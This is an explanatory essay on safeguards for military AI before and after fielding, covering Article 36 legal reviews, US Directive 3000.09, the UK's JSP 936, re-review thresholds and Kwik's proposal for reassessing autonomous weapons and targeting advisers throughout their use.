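# Safeguards for military AI before and after it is put into use

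## What counts as a safeguard before and after use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and, in some weapons, select and attack targets. Any of these uses can lead to civilian deaths or injuries, and militaries guard against that with two kinds of measure. An ex ante safeguard is a measure taken before a system goes into service, or before a given attack, to prevent harm. Testing is the usual example. An ex post safeguard, such as an investigation into a strike that killed civilians, is a measure taken after the system goes into service, or after an attack, to detect harm, explain it and stop it recurring. The usual dividing line is fielding, the release of a system to military units for operational use.

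### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose a unit launches a drone to destroy tanks on a stretch of road. The unit chooses the road, the hours and the type of target. The drone's software then classifies a shape as a tank, and the drone strikes it without anyone approving that strike.

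The drone is still an autonomous weapon despite the unit's earlier choices. In late 2016 states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025 on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", they provisionally agreed that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it to do. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a whole class of targets from which the system selects. A drone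 that hunts for "tanks" selects from a class, so it counts as autonomous.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to the people who decide. For example, a program might compare months of aerial video and mark some buildings as probable weapons stores, and an officer then decides whether to order a strike on any of them. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) discusses systems already in use, including the American system Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video, and Lavender and Gospel, which the Israel Defense Forces have used in Gaza. It cites reporting that such software generated large numbers of targets in Gaza and contributed to strikes that increased harm to civilians.

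On paper, the two types differ in whether a person stands between the software's output and the attack. How much that person adds depends on the time and information available for checking. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds leaves most of the selecting to the software. AI and autonomous weapons also overlap only partly, as Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) point out in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*. Much military AI has nothing to do with such weapons, and a weapon can select targets by fixed rules, without AI.

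### The rules that protect civilians

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with either type of system. Its duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, who cannot pass them to a machine.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Wounded and surrendering fighters are also protected. Some objects gain or lose protection depending on how they are used. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian service. A weapon that by then still treats the bus as a military vehicle will strike a protected object. A tank poses this problem far less often because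 it is military by its nature.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Attackers must hold back if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They judge this before the attack. The rule permits some civilian deaths. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, stresses that the rule limits collateral damage and does not create a general duty to minimise every bad effect of military action.

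The rule on precautions comes closer to such a duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances at the time. A commander choosing the less harmful of two weapons needs to know what each will do, though the law does not require soldiers to understand the physics of a projectile. Much of the legal case for testing starts from this need to know a weapon's effects. Liivoja finds it difficult to see how anyone could take constant care with a system whose effects they do not grasp.

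### A system's life from design to retirement

Different safeguards apply at different stages of a system's life. Many of the measures below appear in the GGE's draft of December 2025, mostly as things that states "should" do. The group's chair told delegates at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the final report also contains measures for various stages of the life cycle (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Neither the draft nor the final report is a treaty. In November, the review conference itself agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not open treaty negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

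In the design stage, developers choose the data from which the system will learn, the tasks it will perform and the controls its users will have. They can build in a way to switch a weapon off or make it self-destruct. They can also prevent it from changing the limits of its own mission through online learning, in which new data continues to change a model after fielding. Some design choices are useful only after an attack. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, suggests that design standards could require a system to log all its inputs and outputs, much as a flight recorder does on an airliner. Without such a log, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a system selected a particular building.

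Engineers then test the system on data, in simulations and in trials to learn where it works and where it fails. The GGE's draft calls for realistic simulations of use in operational environments. Next, government lawyers review whether forces can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to carry out this legal review. The reviewers can refuse approval or attach conditions, such as keeping the weapon out of towns. In practice, testing and review overlap because some states review a weapon at several points during its development. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers decision-support systems, because it is unclear whether software that only advises is a "means or method of warfare".

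When a system is fielded, it passes to the units that will use it, and the main safeguards are training and instructions. Operators need to know what the system can do, under what conditions it performs badly, and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

When a commander and staff plan an attack, they verify the target, estimate the likely harm to civilians and choose a weapon. If a decision-support system suggests a target, a person accepts or rejects it. With an autonomous weapon, the planners may not know which objects it will strike, so they control it mainly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks it may make. During the attack, people can do little except supervise it and stop it if necessary, and they can stop it only if the designers built in a way to do so and communications still work.

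After an attack, the military assesses the result. This can include a civilian harm assessment, which examines whether the attack killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The GGE's draft would require states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the law, and for acting on the findings.

Developers meanwhile issue updates. A large enough change calls for a re-review, which is a new legal or technical review of an already approved system. The GGE's draft would require review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is likely to have. People can also change a system's role by using it differently. Maven's operators experimented with the video tool and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change of function should trigger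 a re-review, since the original approval was for a different use. Finally, the military retires the system because it is obsolete or because its failures have proved too dangerous. Suspension is a milder step that keeps the system out of use while engineers look for the cause of a failure.

### Two starting points for "before" and "after"

Most military AI systems attack repeatedly or advise on many attacks, and each attack has its own before and after. Kwik uses "ex ante" for measures that precede either the adoption of a system or the launch of an attack. A measure taken after adoption but before an attack can therefore count as either before or after use.

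| Measure | Counted from fielding | Counted from a given attack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during development | Before | Before |
| Legal review of a new weapon | Before | Before |
| An officer's approval of a suggested target | After | Before |
| Switching off a weapon in the air | After | During |
| An inquiry that ends between two strikes | After | After the first strike, before the second |
| Re-review following an update | After | After earlier attacks, before later ones |

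Human approval of a strike is the measure most likely to cause confusion, because it happens after the system is fielded, perhaps years after, but before the harm it is meant to prevent. A military that shortens testing and relies on officers to catch mistakes has moved the safeguard from before fielding to after it, but would still correctly describe it as prevention.

An inquiry held between two strikes is also a safeguard both after use and before it. It comes too late for the people killed in the first strike, and it protects those near the second target only if it finishes in time, its findings reach the people planning the second strike, and those people then change something. The two strikes need not involve the same unit. Drones that run the same software share its faults, so an error that one platoon discovers is a warning to every other platoon with that model, including those whose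 own drones have never misfired.

### Three kinds of harm

Civilians can die in an attack that breaks no rule and goes as planned, because proportionality allows some incidental harm. Other civilian deaths, where someone broke a rule or the attack did not go as planned, fall roughly into three groups.

Some harm comes from unlawful intent, such as when a commander orders an attack on people known to be civilians or uses a system to carry one out. Better testing will not prevent this, because the system may work exactly as its user wishes. Other harm comes from carelessness. A military might skip tests, ignore a known fault or feed a system old intelligence. In these cases, someone failed to obtain or act on available knowledge that would have prevented the harm.

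Harm can also come from a failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Kwik calls this a genuine accident and offers two invented cases. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misclassifies people wearing a traditional clothing pattern when it is seen from one particular angle. The testers had included typical regional clothing, but not that angle. This is an edge case, a rare combination of inputs on which a usually reliable system fails. In the second, officers under pressure type urgent-sounding questions into a targeting adviser that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The urgent wording causes the model to favour speed over accuracy. The problem comes to light only after a month, when a non-governmental organisation reports that many approved targets were civilian.

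The cases are hypothetical, so they show how such accidents could happen but not how often they do. The category is also open to abuse. Kwik notes that critics have accused militaries of dismissing incidents as accidents when the real cause was a systemic flaw, such as reliance on outdated intelligence. What testers could have foreseen also depends partly on how hard they tried. Kwik concedes that simulating a high-stress setting might have exposed the adviser's fault, though testers who know they are in an exercise may not write as frightened or hurried officers do.

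Militaries can address civilian harm caused by intent or carelessness by doing the checks they already know how to do and punishing those who ignore the results. Unforeseeable failures make it harder to divide the work between safeguards before and after use because, by definition, no reasonable check before fielding would have found them. A military can avoid such a failure by not fielding the system, or reduce the damage by confining the system to places with few civilians. Otherwise the first failure will happen, and the number of people it harms depends on how quickly someone notices and intervenes. Once the military has good reason to suspect the fault, a repetition is no longer unforeseeable. In both of Kwik's cases the system stayed in use for a month, and his main criticism concerns that month rather than the first mistake.

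Different judgements about these facts lead to four views of how to divide the work. One is that states should establish that a system is safe and lawful before any unit receives it, because failures in the field kill people. Kwik accepts that some faults will appear only in use, and proposes Iterative Assessment, in which militaries keep revising both the legal review and the way they employ a system as results come in. Advocates of rapid fielding want soldiers to have useful systems sooner, and rely on commanders and operators to catch errors before they do harm. The ICRC and others hold that no safeguards are enough for some uses, including autonomous weapons that target people, and that states should prohibit those uses.

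## The case for settling safety before fielding

Those who want safety settled before fielding point out that an army cannot undo a death, whatever it learns or repairs afterwards. A failure in a trial wastes only time and money. If testers had flown the drones in Kwik's hypothetical at the one angle from which the software misread traditional clothing, engineers could have retrained it before it hurt anyone.

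Before a system is fielded, reviewers can also take months over a decision, question the engineers and order another trial, whereas an officer approving targets in combat may have seconds and cannot inspect the software. Rejecting a system is also easier at this stage. Once units have trained on it and built their plans around it, withdrawing it means soldiers have to make up for its loss in the middle of a war.

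Another argument for settling safety first is that fielding a weapon before its faults are known puts people at risk without their consent. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, hear about the dangers and can leave. People who live near a target do none of this, and the benefits of the weapon go mostly to the army that uses it. Advocates of this view can accept that testing misses some faults and still hold that an army should find whatever it can on its own ranges before it exposes strangers to the rest.

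The surest protection is not to field the system at all, since that rules out even the faults no one could foresee. But the soldiers will still fight with something, and if their older weapons are less accurate, more civilians may die. Supporters of settling safety first can reply that commanders know what the older weapons do and can plan around it, so the new system should have to be proven before it replaces them. That reply is good only if the older weapons have a decent record, and it is weak if commanders already know that they tend to destroy houses next to the target.

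### The legal review under Article 36

Treaty law already contains a version of this view. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the state must keep the weapon out of service if every use would be unlawful, and restrict it if only some uses would be.

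The duty to review a weapon begins early. A review at the study stage can be light, and reviewers usually examine the weapon more closely once development starts. If they approve it during development, the review before adoption can be shorter. A state that buys a weapon abroad has to do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on the seller's government.

The treaty does not specify who should carry out the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official could do it, or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that commanders could review complex AI, since they can seldom question the people who built the system. The review also covers human rights law and environmental law, which few commanders know well. Reviewers must understand test results and likely effects well enough to judge them, though they need not be engineers. For much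 military AI, the manufacturer has that knowledge. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can stop companies and states from sharing it.

Reviewers first check that Article 36 applies. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers. If they find none, they measure the weapon against general rules such as distinction. Throughout, they assess its normal or expected use and leave aside possible misuse. Reviews of AI therefore depend heavily on how honestly the military describes the use it expects. If reviewers are told that users will spend twenty minutes checking each suggestion from an AI targeting adviser, but users actually spend twenty seconds, the approval won't cover the way the army uses the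 system.

AI complicates the reviewers' work in other ways. Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network, a kind of software that learns patterns from examples, gave a particular answer. A weapon might tell fighters from civilians in every trial without anyone knowing how, so its compliance may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". The training data may not include the kind of place where the weapon will be used. A system that keeps learning can change after the trials. An adversary may tamper with the software, or alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

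Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to confine the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, or insist on direct human control at all times. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may conclude that forces cannot use the system at all. This is close to what advocates of settling safety first would want, because doubts about a system count against fielding it.

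Reviewers can attach specific conditions to their approval. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In trials it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it with a checklist that commanders would use to judge when it is fit to use. His other example is a real Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes, where the army can strike them more easily than in a tunnel or bunker. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of the risk to other people there and require a careful estimate of collateral damage before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive munition.

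In the second case, the review settles little in advance because the commander still has to make the hardest judgement. The condition protects civilians only if the commander receives it and follows it under pressure.

Officials can still reject a system on technical, strategic or ethical grounds after a favourable legal review. Goussac and Liivoja describe the lawyers' conclusion as one piece of advice among several. But if the lawyers find the expected use unlawful, their advice should override every argument for fielding the system.

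Few states appear to carry out these reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20, while more than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The true number may be higher, since the count is old and governments usually keep their reviews secret, but even if it were three times as high, most parties would still not conduct reviews. The United States and Israel review new weapons although neither has joined the protocol. The United States does so as a matter of policy, and Israel apparently takes a similar position. The ICRC argues that the duty to review weapons also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which require all states to ensure respect for international humanitarian law. Buchan agrees that the Conventions require some legal check before fielding, but he thinks Article 36 requires more because it applies from the study stage onwards and covers every rule of international law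 that binds the state.

### Software that only advises

A decision-support system is hard to call a weapon because it fires nothing. It could still be a "means of warfare", which Buchan takes to be equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack without being a weapon. Under this definition, software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate needs no review. Lavender and Gospel do need review because Lavender marks people as suspected militants and Gospel marks buildings as military objectives, even though officers make the final decisions.

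The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, and a US Army regulation from 1979 counts only those components of a system that directly injure or damage something. The Netherlands and Switzerland go a little further and would include a targeting sensor when reviewing the missile that depends on it. Buchan applies similar logic to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system. Its software detects an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and launches an interceptor in one unbroken sequence, so he treats the whole as a single weapon system. If an officer had to act between the software's prediction and the launch, the software might escape review under the American approach, although it would do much the same work as before.

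Goussac and Liivoja favour a functional approach over arguing about categories. Reviewers would ask what an AI system does and whether international law regulates that function. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) take a similar position from an engineering perspective in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*. They would assess each autonomous capability separately, whatever system it is part of. For facial recognition, for example, developers would record the intended uses, the known risks and the questions that arise at each stage from design to deployment, such as whether the software can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering. Conn and her colleagues warn that a debate focused on autonomous weapons may overlook decision-support software, even though its use could greatly increase civilian deaths.

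Requiring legal review of targeting software seems right as policy, because a review that covers a bomb but not the software that selected its target leaves out a large part of the danger. The legal argument is weaker, because a government that reads "means of warfare" narrowly can decline to review such software without admitting a breach. Article 36 also does not bind Israel, whose systems have prompted much of the debate.

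### Testing and senior approval in the United States

A weapon can be lawful and still work badly, and Article 36 does not require a separate review of how well it performs. Engineers assess performance through verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that a system that meets it does what its users need. Developmental tests take place while the design is still easy to change. Operational tests come later and show how the system performs with its intended users in realistic conditions. All these checks and tests have statistical limits, which are severe for rare faults.

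The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires these checks for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must include opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Many autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials.

In the first round, before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the design. The design has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The officials also check that there are plans for testing and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

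The second round comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. Plans are no longer enough, and the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that lawyers have completed their review, and that operators have adequate training and controls they can understand. The directive treats a prototype in operational use as fielded, so developers cannot avoid this round by calling the weapon a prototype.

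The directive defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

Some weapons need the tests but not the senior approvals. These include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire only at objects, not people. They also include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

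Militaries and experts do not always agree on which weapons count as semi-autonomous. The chair of the United Nations expert group judged a system by what it can do, whereas the directive exempts a weapon if nobody intends it to operate in an autonomous mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. By some measures they could count as autonomous weapons, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, so a military can field them as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to go beyond an exemption without new approval, so the safeguard depends on commanders obeying this rule when radio links fail or targets multiply.

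The same article describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for the tanks one by one. An operator selected the formation, but a drone that searches an area for tanks is close to choosing from a whole class of targets. The answer could determine whether the weapon needed senior approval in the first place.

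The directive leaves a wider gap for software that directs many weapons at once, because it covers only weapon systems. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises their reasoning. Some programs already combine sensor data, assign targets and time the attacks of hundreds of platforms, so in practice they select the targets, but the directive defines autonomy by what the munition does.

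Outsiders can hardly judge how strict the senior approvals are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

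*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The finding is relevant to weapons approval because Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the department's AI principles a condition of senior approval, but it does not show that officials approved any weapon they should have refused.

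The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, as part of a policy to speed up the adoption of AI. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text seems to be the latest public version.

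According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved a bill in June that would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. The bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. However, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request. The House committee's version of the bill leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association considered final passage uncertain that summer.

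### The British approach

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so the treaty requires it to conduct legal reviews. According to Ministry of Defence documents cited by Buchan, British reviewers examine foreign equipment even if another state has already reviewed it and put it into service. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, since it would be wasteful to build a weapon that a later treaty might ban.

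The ministry issued a further set of rules for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules apply to AI across the ministry's work, whether or not it is part of a weapon, and require senior officers to take responsibility for its use. They therefore cover a British AI system that advises on targets. The American officials who approve autonomous weapons may never review an equivalent system, because Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons. The broader scope of the British rules is better for protecting civilians from bad target lists, although it does not guarantee rigorous checks.

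### Freezing the model

Every approval applies to a system as it was on the day of the decision. If the software later changes, the test results may no longer describe it. Advocates of settling safety first therefore propose freezing the model at fielding. Engineers switch off online learning and fix the version, so the weapon keeps running the software that was tested. They can continue training a copy in the laboratory, but units receive the new version only after engineers have tested it and, if it differs enough, lawyers and officials have reviewed it.

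Directive 3000.09 sets out how to test modifications rather than imposing a general freeze. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and should use automated tools whenever feasible. They also look for new operating states. A weapon might, for example, have one state for searching and another for attacking. If an update adds a state, testers examine how the weapon behaves in it. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to repeat operational testing on the whole system.

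A military that buys a model from a company also has to control the company's updates, since a remote change to the software can make an earlier approval worthless. The White House memorandum calls for contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose is to protect those forces, but a freeze on changes would need the same terms.

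Freezing a model has a drawback, because conditions change during a war. If the enemy adopts new camouflage, snow falls, or the front moves into a town, the weapon encounters data unlike the data from its trials. This problem is known as distribution shift, and a model that cannot adapt may make more mistakes than it did when officials approved it. A military can respond by withdrawing the weapon, restricting it further or preparing a new version. The first two are safer for civilians in the short run, while the third requires more engineering and review.

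Directive 3000.09 sets up an elaborate system of prior approval, but it still provides for faults that appear in the field. Before fielding, monitoring must be in place for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in later operations.

Frequent updates make it harder to settle safety before fielding. Goussac and Liivoja observe that AI needs changes over time to stay safe and effective, and that buying it can be more like buying a service than buying goods. A review process designed for a missile that stays much the same for years is hard to apply to a system that keeps changing. Each update has to wait for approval, and the longer the wait, the stronger the temptation to decide that the update is too small to need review.

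### How much change makes a system new

Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, means and methods, so lawyers need to know when a modified system becomes a new one. Buchan argues that it does when the change is material. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects the idea that reviewers must keep AI under review throughout its life. Governments have set different thresholds.

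| Rule | What leads to a new review |
|---|---|
| Buchan's reading of Article 36 | A material change, judged case by case |
| UK Ministry of Defence statement, 2016 | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that takes the weapon outside its earlier approval |
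| Australian guide, 2024 | No single trigger: legal review of autonomous weapons extends across their whole life, including service |

Buchan's examples are easy because anyone can see what the engineers changed. With a neural network, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Retraining a drone's software on some new pictures of tanks might make it better at recognizing tanks but also more likely to mistake a tractor for one. Nobody can tell whether such a change is material by reading a description of it. Engineers have to test the new version before lawyers can decide whether it needs a new review, so testing can't be limited to changes that lawyers have already called material.

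Small changes can also add up. If reviewers compare each update only with the previous version, twenty minor updates could produce a very different weapon without a new review. Directive 3000.09 avoids this in principle by requiring comparison with the version that senior officials approved. But the service or agency responsible for the weapon has to notice the difference and resubmit the weapon. A working group can advise on whether it needs approval, but only on request. The people making that first judgement may well want to field the update quickly.

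A low threshold like the British one leaves less room for such judgements. It would require a review when software such as Maven moved from analysing video to targeting, which the American directive probably would not, because Maven is not itself a weapon. Read literally, though, it would also require lawyers to review every slight improvement, and a small office with hundreds of files may start approving them without much thought. Buchan's threshold would avoid that work but lead to disputes over what is material. Neither rule applies when the software and its use stay the same but the military learns that the system is more dangerous than its reviewers believed.

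## The case for reassessing a system throughout its use

Some faults appear only after a system is in use. Kwik proposed Iterative Assessment to address them in June 2025, and published it again in 2026 as a book chapter. He wants it to prevent later accidents, though he does not expect it to prevent the first.

The proposal assumes that a military is acting in good faith and has already carried out the tests, reviews and precautions that the law requires. Iterative Assessment does not excuse a military that failed at this earlier stage by fielding a system without trying to understand it.

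### When only the knowledge changes

Kwik distinguishes two kinds of change. A factual transformation is a change in the system or its surroundings, such as a software update or a new enemy disguise. An epistemic transformation is a change in what people know about a system that has stayed the same. Both of his cases are epistemic, because people discovered something the system could do all along. His drones could misread the traditional clothing pattern from one angle when they passed their tests, and they still could a month into the operation. The language model in his other case could always pick up urgency from the wording of a question.

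Most rules on re-review, including the British and American ones, cover only factual changes, so they don't cover a hidden fault in an unchanged drone. Freezing the model doesn't help either, because the frozen model and every copy of it keep the same faults.

One exception is a Belgian procedure from 2018, quoted by Kwik, that sends a weapon back for evaluation if relevant new information becomes available after the review. Kwik cites it as an example of review during development, but the sentence he quotes isn't limited to development, so on its face it would also cover a fault found in combat. Making sure that someone collects the information and gets it to the lawyers is harder than writing such a clause.

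Buchan thinks that only a material change makes a weapon new, but he accepts that a state must review an unchanged weapon again in one case, when the state's legal obligations change. Strong evidence that the first review was badly wrong about the weapon's effects seems as good a reason to look again as a new treaty. Buchan could reply that the first review considered the effects but not the new rules, but if the reviewers were badly wrong about the effects, they never really considered those either.

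The two kinds of change can follow one another. Once engineers know about the clothing pattern, they may retrain the drone's software on pictures taken from the troublesome angle. The modified weapon then needs new tests and may have new faults.

### Iterative Review

The first half of the proposal extends the legal review into the period when the system is in use. Kwik gives this extended review four features, following the engineering proposal *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022).

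The review is provisional, so a finding of lawfulness records what the reviewers reasonably believed on the information they had, and the system may still have undiscovered faults. It is longitudinal, continuing after fielding with no closing date. It is also adaptive, which means that reviewers revise earlier findings as data arrives and any new restriction takes effect without procedural delay. Finally, it is proactive, in that reviewers collect data from the field rather than wait for a complaint. The other features achieve little without this one, because a provisional approval that nobody checks differs from an ordinary approval only in its disclaimer.

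Kwik thinks a second review would probably still find that forces can use the drones lawfully, because the fault is rare. The reviewers could add a condition that keeps the drones out of regions where many people wear traditional clothing with distinct patterns. But he considers it reasonable to revoke the targeting adviser's approval altogether, because officers will be under pressure again and the model could respond in the same way.

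The harm occurred within a month, and either decision would probably take longer than that. The drone flights and the officers' typing would continue in the meantime, so the second half of the proposal is for the units themselves.

### Watching for harm and passing on reports

Kwik wants commanders to use the same aircraft, sensors and analysts that gather intelligence before an attack to find out afterwards what the system did to civilians. He calls this task Iterative Awareness. Assessment is already the last of the six phases in NATO's targeting cycle. But Kwik concedes that it often exists more in theory than in practice, and that assessments after a strike mostly establish whether the attack achieved its military aim.

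Reports then have to reach other units with the same system, as well as senior officers and legal reviewers. In the drone case, several platoons had misidentified civilians, but each commander knew only about their own incidents. Weapons malfunction often enough that one bad strike gives a commander little reason to suspect the software.

Kwik's approach draws on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. He does not put numbers on it, but some invented ones show how much sharing matters. Suppose that the commanders begin by thinking there is a 1% chance that the drones have a systematic fault affecting local civilians. If there is such a fault, each platoon has a 60% chance of an incident in the first week. If there isn't, ordinary error still gives each platoon a 5% chance. A commander who knows only that their own platoon has had an incident should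 now put the chance of a systematic fault at about 11%:

0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11

If there are three platoons, all three have had an incident and the commanders pool their reports, the chance rises to about 95%:

0.01 × 0.6³ / (0.01 × 0.6³ + 0.99 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.95

The second figure holds only if ordinary errors in the three platoons are independent and the platoons know whom they have killed. The errors would not be independent if all three platoons were working from the same bad intelligence. Still, three commanders who share what they have seen can be nearly certain that errors each might have blamed on bad luck have another cause.

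Automatic logs could take over part of the work, and Kwik suggests that they would make the whole process cheaper and so more attractive to militaries. But if the software classified a farmer as a fighter, the log will record a fighter. Logs can help engineers explain an error only after someone has discovered it by looking at the site, talking to residents or reading what outside organisations report.

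*Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) presents a toolkit for developers, buyers, commanders and operators that sets out the factors relevant to complying with international humanitarian law. One factor is the delay between a system's impact and when its users can notice it, which may depend on how the military organises its reporting. Commanders have reason to consider this delay before an attack, and could reasonably refuse to send a new system to a place where nobody would be able to check the results for weeks.

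### Four commanders and one faulty drone

The last part of the proposal, Proactive Response, requires commanders to change how they plan the next attack once reports give them good reason to doubt a system. This applies even to commanders whose own drones have never misfired.

Suppose the pooled reports show the drones repeatedly attacking local civilians. Nobody in the field knows about the clothing pattern or the angle, because discovering them would take detailed technical analysis. Kwik imagines four platoon commanders who respond differently.

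| Commander | Response | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stops using the drones | Nothing further, as far as the drones are concerned |
| B | Orders extra surveillance and launches only if it finds no local civilians in the area | Surveillance that finds everyone |
| C | Uses the drones only in defence, for example against counterattacks where no local civilians are present | Knowing that no civilians are there |
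| D | Launches after a visual check that no local civilians are wearing distinctive clothing | Clothing being the cause |

He considers the first three responses equally valid, though they are not equally safe. A's order rules out another misidentification by a drone, but the platoon may then use artillery instead. B's order fails if a family is indoors when the surveillance aircraft passes. But all three commanders have dealt with the risk described in the reports, which is to local civilians in general.

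D has dealt with a narrower problem than the reports support. D's guess is almost correct, but D has no way of knowing that, because the reports show only that the victims were local civilians. The software might be reacting to the tools they carry or the way they gather at a well, and in that case the drones would go on killing people in plain clothes after D's check had found nothing wrong. Under Kwik's rule, a commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation until evidence narrows it down. The law judges commanders on what they knew at the time, so D's decision is unreasonable even if it happens to save everyone.

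This rule makes the drone less useful, since a broad precaution restricts it more than a narrow one would. That gives commanders a reason to send their data to the engineers quickly. If the engineers confirm that clothing is the trigger, a check like D's would at least address the right danger, though it would still have to detect every patterned shawl.

### Suspending the targeting adviser

The targeting adviser made mistakes because officers under pressure typed urgent questions into it. Kwik thinks the same pressure probably also explains why nobody noticed the mistakes, since planning the next attack took precedence over checking the last one.

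Proper tracking of civilian harm would have shown that the adviser was often wrong, though not why. Commanders could keep a faulty drone away from the people it endangered, but they would have had no way to tell which of the adviser's suggestions were sound. Kwik concludes that suspending the adviser would probably have been the only appropriate immediate response.

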